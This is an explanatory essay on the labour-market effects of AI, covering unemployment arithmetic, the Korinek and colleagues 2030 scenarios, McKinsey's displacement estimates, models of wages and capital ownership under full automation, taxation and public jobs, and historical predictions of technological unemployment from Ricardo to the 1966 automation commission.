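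*Places versus People*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, followed individual workers and found that those who had been hurt mostly did not benefit from the recovery. After 2010, hiring outside manufacturing more than made up for the lost factory jobs in the exposed areas, but young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for nearly all of it. Most of the existing workers stayed in the area and in the labour market but did not fully regain their earnings. A town's job count can therefore recover while its former factory workers remain poorer, and the third claim depends on this distinction.

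Workers displaced by AI could fare better or worse than those displaced by Chinese imports. Office jobs are spread across many cities, so fewer places would lose their main source of income, and office workers have more schooling than most factory workers. But an accountant who lost a job at a furniture maker because of imports could still work for a hospital, whereas if AI does accounts, the hospital may not be hiring accountants either.

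### How many lost jobs make 10 per cent unemployment

Slow re-employment affects the unemployment rate through a simple formula. Let s be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month and become unemployed, and f the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. If u is the unemployment rate, unemployment is steady when as many people lose work as find it:

s × (1 − u) = f × u, so u = s ÷ (s + f)

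If 1 per cent of workers become unemployed each month and 25 per cent of unemployed people find work, unemployment settles at 3.8 per cent, which is close to normal for the United States. It would reach 10 per cent if only 9 per cent of unemployed people found work each month, so that the average search lasted 11 months instead of four. The same would happen if the job-finding rate stayed at 25 per cent but about 2.8 per cent of workers became unemployed each month.

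Job losses alone are unlikely to cause high unemployment. If AI removes one job in ten over five years, on top of ordinary turnover, the monthly rate of job loss, s, rises by about 0.17 percentage points. Unemployment then rises only to 4.5 per cent, provided displaced workers find work as quickly as everyone else. Raising s to 2.8 per cent would take almost 11 times as much displacement over the same period, which is more jobs than the country has.

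The figure is much higher if people displaced by AI take longer to find work than others do. If they take 20 months on average, about 3.3 per cent of workers (0.17 × 20) are between jobs at any time because of AI. Adding the usual 3.8 per cent brings unemployment to about 7 per cent. It would reach 10 per cent only if the search lasted more than three years on average. Forecasts of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment therefore depend mainly on displaced people being unable to find work for years, and most of the argument ought to be about whether that will happen. The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work.

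Displaced white-collar workers may face long job searches. In survey data from 2010–19, only 19 per cent of unemployed white-collar workers who found a job took one outside white-collar work. For managers and professionals the share was 10 per cent. Ordinarily this does little harm, because other white-collar jobs are available. If AI reduces demand for all white-collar work at once, displaced workers would have to move into other kinds of work, which few have done before.

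### Three scenarios for 2030

Those survey figures come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models this problem. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September, and its five contributors include Anton Korinek, whom Tawil counts among the alarmed, and Anthropic's Peter McCrory. The model turns each set of assumptions into paths for output, pay and unemployment so that readers can compare the results. The paper does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

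The share of work that AI performs is the share of tasks it affects multiplied by how often people use it for them. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and did 10 per cent of the work on those tasks, or 1.4 per cent of all work.

AI either helps a worker with a task or does it alone. When it does the task alone, all the pay the worker would have earned for it goes to the owners of the machines, even if automation saves little money. New tasks for people offset part of the lost pay.

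The elasticity between tasks is 0.5, so if one kind of task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the rest, people buy only about 5 per cent more of it. They therefore spend less on it in total and more on everything else, which raises the demand for work that AI cannot do. In Anthropic's example, faster designs and permits could lead to more construction projects and more work for builders.

AI affects only white-collar jobs, which make up 62.4 per cent of employment. The economy adjusts as workers move from these jobs into other occupations, such as building and cooking.

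Unemployed office workers who apply for jobs outside white-collar work are much less likely to be hired than people with experience there, and employers in growing occupations take time to advertise all the posts they need to fill. Wages also adjust slowly. A large enough pay cut would keep every white-collar worker employed, but pay moves only halfway to that level each year, and firms lay people off in the meantime.

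| What Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain in productivity on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
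| Effectiveness of a white-collar worker's search outside white-collar work, compared with inside | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of missing posts that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
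| White-collar employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, white-collar workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| White-collar pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario gives a result within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 per cent, and it needs the share of work done with AI to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. About 60 per cent of the labour force works in white-collar jobs, so when those jobs fall by 21.5 per cent, about 13 in every 100 workers lose them. Overall unemployment rises by 8 points, which means that only about 5 of the 13 have found work in other occupations. In the much milder substantial scenario, 2.5 in every 100 workers lose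 white-collar jobs and 1.8 of them have moved to other occupations by 2030, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper, *What will our economic future look like?*

Even in the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, but the economy is 32 per cent larger, so their total pay barely changes. Nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher. White-collar workers lose 31 per cent of their combined pay, while other workers' combined pay rises by about the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would restore what white-collar workers had lost.

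Unemployment in this model depends partly on how fast wages are assumed to adjust. If white-collar pay adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, only 2.6 per cent of white-collar workers would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, 24 per cent would be unemployed and pay would be 2.8 per cent higher than without AI. Economists disagree about how fast wages adjust to a shock like this, so the 17.9 per cent figure is imprecise. Nearly all displaced workers in the model can find work if they accept a large enough loss of income, which would make the third claim look false and the fourth look true for this group.

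The assumption about new tasks matters even more. The paper gives a formula for how many white-collar jobs would remain if people could change occupations freely. With the extreme scenario's inputs, the number of jobs falls by 23 per cent. If people gained one new task for every two that AI automated, it would fall by 10 per cent. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that people gained new tasks at that rate from 1987 to 2017, and in the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones. So the worst outcome requires AI to spread quickly and people to gain fewer new tasks, relative to those automated, than they did in either period.

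### Objections and omissions

Eighteen economists commented on a draft, and Anthropic has published their main criticisms without names. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink. They have a point about the elasticity of 0.5, which rules out the Jevons effect. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates run from below one to above one. But raising it to 1.5 in their formula only reduces the fall in white-collar jobs from 23 to 21 per cent in the extreme scenario, because AI does 90 per cent of its work alone there, and lower prices create no jobs in work done without people. The objection is stronger against the milder scenarios, where people still do much of the work alongside AI.

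Other reviewers called the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Some thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that AI might speed up technological progress far more than it does in the model. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, partly because research in the model still depends on physical work.

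Reviewers also pointed out that the model does not follow individual workers. In it, a displaced analyst who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage on the first day, whereas displaced workers in Pennsylvania lost 25 per cent of their earnings. The model also fixes the size of the labour force, so people who would in reality retire early or drop out count as unemployed. It therefore probably overstates the unemployment rate and understates the fall in participation that the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect.

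The division into two groups is crude. Anthropic's summary lists nursing as a less exposed job that displaced office workers might move into, but the paper classifies registered nurses as white-collar, along with managers and software engineers.

The model has no recessions, and weak demand cannot cause job losses in it. In reality, laid-off workers spend less, which can lead shops and restaurants to lay off staff. That spiral is central to Citrini's scenario for 2028, and a model that excludes it cannot be evidence against it. The model also leaves out spending on data centres, which has been creating demand, and advances in robotics, which matter because displaced workers can only move into manual jobs if robots have not taken them. Governments and central banks do nothing in any of the model's scenarios, although in a real slump of this size they would presumably cut interest rates, extend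 benefits and pay for retraining.

### What the public expects

The scenarios differ widely, so it is useful to know which one people believe. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely workers would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long someone displaced by it would take to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues entered each person's answers into the model.

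The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40 per cent of what it could do, and a displaced worker to spend about eight months looking for work. For the 3,259 people who answered every question, the model's median results were GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 per cent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The respondents were not asked to forecast unemployment, and they might not have accepted the model's figure.

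People also seem to think AI will change other people's jobs more than their own. White-collar workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 per cent of white-collar work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, they gave a median answer of 27 per cent.

### McKinsey's 11 million

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that by 2035 automation could reduce the demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million American jobs, while growth elsewhere creates demand for more than 40 million. Much of that change would take place within occupations. About 11 million workers, 7 per cent of the total, might have to change occupation, but the estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending mainly on how fast firms automate.

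McKinsey's 11 million over nine years is about 1.2 million people a year. The substantial scenario implies a similar pace, nearly 4 million white-collar jobs (3.9 per cent) in three and a half years. The extreme scenario implies about 21 million in the same period, five times as fast. McKinsey's pace would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the monthly rate of job loss, so it would hardly raise unemployment unless those people had unusual trouble finding work.

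Displaced workers might find other work, but only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half face large gaps in skills, lower wages or the need for a new credential. More than 70 per cent of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid 40 per cent of jobs, such as office support and retail, while about 60 per cent of the growth is in the best-paid 40 per cent. To find work, an office clerk would therefore usually have to move into a better-paid job that requires more skills.

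McKinsey expects job growth mainly in health care, construction and management. Korinek and colleagues put managers and most health professionals in the group that shrinks, so the two forecasts differ on where displaced workers would go. If AI turns out to do much of a manager's job, those workers would have fewer of McKinsey's growing fields to move into.

Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. Employers can drop requirements they set themselves, but legislators or regulators would have to change those set by law.

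## Could the loss of income from work be permanent?

Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, displaced office workers can earn a living in other occupations, because AI has not reached those. The last of the five claims, that the loss is permanent, concerns a later stage, when machines can do the other occupations too. The argument for it has these steps:

1. Machines become able to do all valuable work, physical as well as mental.
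2. People's labour then earns little.
3. Nearly all income goes to the owners of assets.
4. People without assets have no means of acquiring them.
5. Governments do not correct this.

The argument could fail at any step. Machines might do everything while wages stay well above the cost of living, or wages might disappear while everyone lives on dividends. Current tests of AI cannot show whether the first step is true, because they leave out manual work. Economists have still worked out in some detail what would follow if it were.

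### Wages when machines can do everything

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, computers and buildings. The model ranks tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them, and machines take over the least demanding tasks first. As long as capital is plentiful, people do only the tasks that machines cannot, and the scarcity of workers keeps pay high. If automation outruns the supply of capital, there are more displaced workers than the remaining tasks can employ. Some then have to compete with machines on automated tasks, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of the machines that could replace a worker on those tasks.

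The table applies their formula to their starting values, in which machines already do 61 per cent of tasks. It sets the starting wage at 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Doubling the capital stock more than makes up for the fall in wages from automating 80 per cent of tasks, but barely helps at 90 per cent. If capital stays the same, wages reach their lowest level when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks, so wages can collapse while people are still needed for nearly a fifth of tasks.

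Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages change as automation proceeds. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising along with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. If that takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but harder ones remain. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. Somebody who lost a career at 55 might never benefit from that recovery, though their children would.

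*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) looks further ahead, to an economy where AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. People's labour still has some value, because replacing a person uses computing power that could do something else. Wages generally settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. The exception is some inessential work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, which people may keep doing for less, since firms would automate it if it paid that much.

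Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers, which would make the computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If computing power doubled every year, it would match eight billion brains in 16 to 23 years. It would do so sooner if AI could do people's work with less computing than a brain uses, as it already does for arithmetic.

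Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, where "before AI" means an economy with no computing power at all. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh, because the 36 in the table is likewise what people would earn if they worked without any capital. Both results show only that machines cannot push average pay below what people could produce without them. Today's workers earn far more than that because they have machines to work with, so their pay could fall a long way before reaching that minimum.

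Wages might also rise permanently. *Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), a keynote at the Bank of England, draws on a survey of growth models by Korinek and the economist Philip Trammell, and distinguishes machines that reproduce themselves from machines that improve themselves. Self-reproducing machines compete with workers, which holds wages down to the cost of a machine. Self-improving machines speed up technological progress, which makes everything, including people, more productive. Wages therefore keep growing in Restrepo's version with automated science, though more slowly than output, and the labour share still goes to zero.

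At present, automation still seems to raise average pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that a further fall caused by automation would raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) similarly finds that wages rise if AI complements workers, but that they fall if AI can replace workers completely. Rising wages today are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to pay if AI could do so.

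### Keeping a job that does not pay enough

The best-known reply to step two is comparative advantage, the idea that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything, provided the machines have something more valuable to do. In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines an AI five times as good as a human doctor. If the same computing power would earn twice as much doing electrical engineering, it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the appointments to the doctor.

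Consider a made-up economy with two goods. In an hour, a machine can cook 20 meals or draw 100 designs, while a person can cook two meals or draw one design. There are too few machines to make everything people want, so they do some of both. A machine could draw five designs in the time it takes to cook a meal, so a meal sells for as much as five designs. A person who cooks 16 meals in an eight-hour day can therefore trade them for 80 designs. Without machines, the same person could have drawn only eight in a day. The cook keeps the job, can eat as well as before, and can buy ten times as many designs.

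Now suppose that machines become cheap to build and that energy, which the cook also needs, limits how many can run. A machine uses 10 units of energy an hour, or half a unit per meal, and the cook's stove uses 0.4 units per meal. A meal still sells for as much as five designs, and cooking is still the person's comparative advantage. But competition from machines holds the price of a meal at half a unit of energy. The cook's 16 meals sell for 8 units, the stove uses 6.4, and the remaining 1.6 units buy 3.2 meals. If food, rent and heating cost as much as ten meals a day, the cook can still find work but cannot live on the income. If engineers then cut the machine's energy use by a fifth, the price of a meal falls to the 0.4 units that the stove uses, and the cook earns nothing.

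Comparative advantage can therefore protect jobs without protecting pay. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Barnett argues that it is compatible with wages too low to buy food. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but gives no calculation for these odds. His long-run argument is that innovation must eventually slow, because even 1 per cent annual growth in productivity for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would then limit output, as land did before the Industrial Revolution. This argument gives no reason to expect low wages in this century.

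Smith accepts the problem. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed because cars made better use of urban land and of the human time that horses needed. He thinks people will probably be safer than horses were, because a shortage of chips, which people do not need to live, may limit AI before a shortage of energy does. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. He also wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

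A resource in fixed supply can hurt wages even if some tasks always need people. When Korinek and Suh add one that receives 10 per cent of income to their slow scenario, wages peak after about 10 years instead of rising indefinitely, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Restrepo replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and land rents together would still rise. But people who own no land would not receive those rents. In the example, a cook who also owned 6.4 units of energy a day could still afford 16 meals.

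### Who owns the machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, takes up the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each new piece earned less and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, extra capital keeps its value, and the share of income going to its owners rises towards 100 per cent.

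The essay measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to 0.75. It would probably rise further, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which don't help produce AI or robots. The coefficient for shares in public companies is above 0.9. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

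Two invented households show what this means for step four. Both earn $60,000 a year from work. One owns $500,000 of assets that return 5 per cent and spends $60,000 a year. The other owns nothing and spends $50,000 a year. Then both lose their pay, and the return on assets rises to 20 per cent. In the last two rows, the government takes $40,000 a year from the household with assets and gives it to the other, which spends $35,000 and saves $5,000. Prices stay the same.

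| Household | Pay | Income from assets | Tax or transfer | Total income in first year | Assets after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, today | $60,000 | $25,000 | 0 | $85,000 | $814,000 |
| Non-owners, today | $60,000 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 | $126,000 |
| Owners, no pay | 0 | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 | $1,538,000 |
| Non-owners, no pay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners, no pay, taxed | 0 | $100,000 | −$40,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 |
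| Non-owners, no pay, with transfer | 0 | 0 | +$40,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |

The non-owners need the transfer to start saving, however high the return. With it, they save slightly more in ten years than they do today from wages. This assumes that they earn the same 20 per cent return as the owners; at 5 per cent, they would have only $63,000. Trammell and Patel doubt that small savers would earn as much as the owners, because the best returns increasingly come from private companies, which held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

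Ensuring that nobody is poor would not ensure that anybody can move up. If the transfer were $35,000, the non-owners could live as they do in the last row but would never own anything, and neither would their children. They would be a permanent underclass in the strict sense, though a comfortable one. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, predict in *Life after work* (2025) that most people will become vastly better off while wages collapse. Even if they are right, that would not ensure that people could move up. To make that possible, Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Otherwise, they warn, a family that spends its fortune could almost never recover it.

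In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. It would get there only if people had no comparative advantage in anything or if capital grew without limit. Capital will grow without limit only if its return always exceeds what investors demand, which Albrecht puts at about 33 per cent a year: 3 per cent for waiting, and 30 per cent because fast progress makes last year's AI equipment obsolete. Returns in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios exceed that rate only because the scenarios assume that capital yields 50 per cent.

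If accumulation stopped with the capital share at 70 per cent and the economy had tripled, workers' total pay would be 50 per cent higher than today. This is a serious objection to step two, but most people can still fall behind even if total pay is high. Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars may earn ever more while automation devalues everyone else's labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, even while average pay in the remaining jobs rises.

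### What might keep people earning or owning

Customers may still insist on human priests, athletes or nurses even if machines perform better, and Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing under full automation. If buyers spent a tenth of national income on human services and the economy were six times larger, workers would earn as much in total as they do now. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI had all the skill of the best ones and was always available. Some of this demand depends on laws, such as a rule that judges must be human, and would last only as long as voters could defend those laws. Workers in these human services would also have little leverage, because a strike by musicians, for example, would not shut down power stations.

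AI may automate physical work much later than office work. Electricians and carers would then keep their pay and their ability to strike, perhaps for decades, and displaced office workers could retrain for such jobs. The argument for permanent income loss would still apply once physical work was automated too. The delay may be the best time to change who owns capital, because workers would still have some power to demand it. But electricians gain when office services become cheaper, so they may not vote to compensate displaced accountants.

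Falling prices help anyone who still has some income, but higher land and energy prices could offset much of the gain. If machines made everything 90 per cent cheaper, a household could live as well on $6,000 as it now does on $60,000. Suppose instead that a third of its current budget goes on land and energy, and their prices double as data centres compete for them. Even if everything else became 90 per cent cheaper, the household would need $44,000, including $40,000 for land and energy. Korinek expects the prices of machine-made goods to keep falling, while anything that needs a human touch stays scarce. How much land and energy people get is partly a political decision. Smith's proposed limits on data centres would need the support of voters whose work the data centres' owners no longer needed.

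Pensions and public funds already spread the ownership of some capital. *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* (Sperling, 2026) reports that the richest tenth of American households hold 87 per cent of stock market wealth and that about 40 per cent of Americans have no retirement savings plan. Australia, by contrast, ranks 55th by population but has the fourth-largest retirement system in the world because of its national pension scheme. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. But pensions built from wages receive no new contributions once wages stop. A government that waited until then to spread ownership would have to take capital from owners who no longer need workers.

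### Taxes, transfers and political power

The most important objection to the permanence argument is that voters can tax the owners and share the money, as they do in the last two rows of the table. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in a democracy than it is today, because governments would no longer have to limit taxes to keep people working hard, and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay.

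Taxing capital has two practical problems. The first is that capital can move to countries with lower taxes. If capital returns 5 per cent a year and investors put all new money into the lower-taxed of two countries, that country will have twice as much of their capital as the other in about a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, it takes a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want a worldwide tax, which they admit would be hard to agree on. The second problem is that owners may save less, which Albrecht points out even a worldwide tax would not prevent. There would then be less capital, and wages would fall as long as firms still employ people. A tax on consumption avoids much of this because it treats spending now and later alike, and Trammell and Patel have added it to their essay as an option. A tax on land and other natural resources would also avoid it, but those earn only about 5 per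 cent of income.

A deeper worry is that voters might lose the power to tax. Some economists and historians argue that democracy spread because industrialisation gave large numbers of workers the power to stop production. If AI removes that power, the owners of the machines might ignore election results, or a ruler with robot soldiers might cancel elections. Workers may also lose influence as savers. In Edhan and Hellman's account, automation at first depends partly on workers' savings, so displacing workers too fast could leave too little money for it. This limit ends at what they call breakaway, when the owners can pay for further automation out of their own income.

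Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI may spread widely. They hope people will find a tamer form of this power that is still strong enough to let them demand a say in making laws. They compare this to people going to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit. The analogy assumes that people can build political power as easily as muscle, and the essay does not explain how they would do so. A threat to cause havoc may also lead governments to increase surveillance instead of giving people a say.

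Pensioners are better evidence that people can keep political influence without working. They cannot strike, yet American voters have kept Social Security and Medicare. But today's pensioners paid contributions, have working children, and live under a government that depends on taxes from wages, so the precedent would be weaker if those conditions disappeared. The power argument shows that step five is more likely to hold if governments wait until wages have collapsed, and that a transfer legislators must renew each year is less secure than assets people own. It does not show that redistribution would fail.

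### Jobs or payments

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues against relying on payments at all. He assumes that AI will cause enormous job losses and some lasting fall in the demand for workers, but will not end most work. He wants the government to use the gains from AI to keep people employed, mainly by funding millions of "double dignity jobs", in which well-paid workers help others to live with dignity. These workers could be carers for disabled and elderly people, school counsellors, or advisers for people leaving prison. There is plenty of such work to do, since American schools, for example, have one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils.

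A universal basic income on the scale that Andrew Yang proposed would cost over $3 trillion a year. Shared among 270 million adults, $3 trillion comes to about $11,000 each, which is not enough to live on, let alone save. Sperling calculates that 20 million public jobs at $75,000 each, with child allowances, wage bonuses and training, would cost about $1 trillion less than that basic income. The jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion and would roughly match the number of office jobs lost in the extreme scenario for 2030.

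The comparison favours public jobs over a universal payment only if many people can still find other work or already have an income. If nobody had either, 20 million jobs would leave most adults with nothing, while the payment would reach them all. Sperling acknowledges that many displaced workers would not want these jobs or be suited to them. The jobs would also require the same tax revenue and political support as the payments. Semafor quotes Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute, who considers a federal "universal high income" premature and too costly. Opponents of large new spending could object to 20 million public jobs on similar grounds.

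Sperling prefers jobs because work gives people purpose and social connection. The argument about power gives another reason, which he does not use. Carers and teachers can organise, and families notice when they stop working, whereas people who receive payments have no work to withhold. Public jobs could therefore preserve some of the bargaining power that automation removes. That advantage would disappear if machines could care and teach well enough that families no longer missed the human workers.

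## Earlier predictions of mass unemployment from machines

Economists and inventors have warned for two hundred years that machines would leave large numbers of people without work, but total employment has kept growing. Some of the famous predictions were conditional, however, and some of the workers they concerned never recovered, so this record is less conclusive than AI sceptics often assume.

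### Ricardo and Keynes

The English economist David Ricardo had believed that workers who lost their jobs to a machine would soon find others, because employers would use the same capital to hire them elsewhere. In 1821, in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he changed his mind and wrote that machinery was "often very injurious" to workers.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 supports workers. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine worth £7,500, so they produce only half the usual food and necessities. At the end of the year the capitalist takes the normal £2,000 profit and still owns £20,000. But only £5,500 of it can now pay for labour, 42 per cent of the old sum, so more than half of the jobs are gone.

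Ricardo gave no date and no national figure. He assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but wrote that real discoveries are gradual and mostly affect how people invest new savings. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more, and in time they would use those savings to employ as many people as before. So he expected the demand for labour to keep growing, though more slowly than capital.

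This warning was conditional, and it held up fairly well. Britain's population grew by almost half between 1821 and 1851, and employment grew with it. But the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages began to grow in line with output around the middle of the century, too late to help most people who were adults in 1821.

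John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He called such unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", which writers who quote the phrase as a prophecy tend to leave out. He predicted that by 2030, without major wars or much population growth, living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and people might work 15 hours a week.

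Neither condition held, yet British and American incomes have reached the range Keynes predicted. He was far too optimistic about leisure, since full-time workers in Britain still work more than 36 hours a week. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, called the prediction "far off the mark", which is fair about the hours but not the incomes. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, explains the long hours by noting that few people would now accept the housing or health care of Keynes's day in return for a shorter week. Keynes also expected farming, mining and manufacturing to need only a quarter of the labour they then used. Today those sectors employ fewer than one British worker in ten, partly because of imports, and the others work in services.

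### The automation scare

After the Second World War the fear moved from factory machines to computers. Around 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he expected automatic machines to threaten office jobs as much as manual ones.

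In the best-known forecast of the period, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The American Interest dates this to 1956, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960 and shows that Simon was describing what would be technically possible. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, operating equipment such as earth-movers, unstructured problem-solving and face-to-face services.

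Simon's technical forecast failed, since the machines of 1980 could do very little of what people do. His economic forecast did much better, because he never predicted mass unemployment. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called automation a "bogeyman" and noted that unemployment was below 4 per cent. But the letter overestimated income growth. It forecast average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, a doubling every twenty years. Adjusted for prices, the median American family's income rose by well under a third between 1966 and 1986.

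In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of writers, academics and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum that came much closer to today's forecasts. It described three upheavals, in computer-controlled production ("cybernation"), weapons and human rights. Gunnar Myrdal, who had just brought the word "underclass" into American debate, signed it. The committee wrote that "a permanent impoverished and jobless class" was already forming, and that private firms would not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years.

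The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution reported that since 1960, output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year, well above the earlier average, and unemployment had stayed at 5.5 per cent or more. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, it said, private industry had supplied only about 200,000 by its own efforts. It also said a machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. The committee argued that official figures left out about four million people who wanted work, many of whom had stopped looking. It expected that jobs would no longer distribute income, so it asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

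Private firms then added more than nine million jobs in five years, and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in 1969. The share of Americans in poverty fell from 19 to 12 per cent. The committee had measured private job creation over a period that included two recessions, and mistook weak demand for the effect of machines.

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. Unemployment was about 5 per cent when Johnson signed the law creating it in August 1964 and 3.8 per cent when it reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

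The commission reasoned that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labour force, less any fall in working hours. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year, and another 0.4 points would have stopped unemployment rising. After 1960, tax cuts and government spending pushed growth above 4.5 per cent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent. Machines improved at least as fast in those years as before, so they could not have been the main cause of the earlier unemployment.

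This answer was also conditional, because the commission looked only ten years ahead and assumed that governments would keep demand growing. It recommended that the government act as employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income, but three trade union leaders among its members complained that the report lacked urgency.

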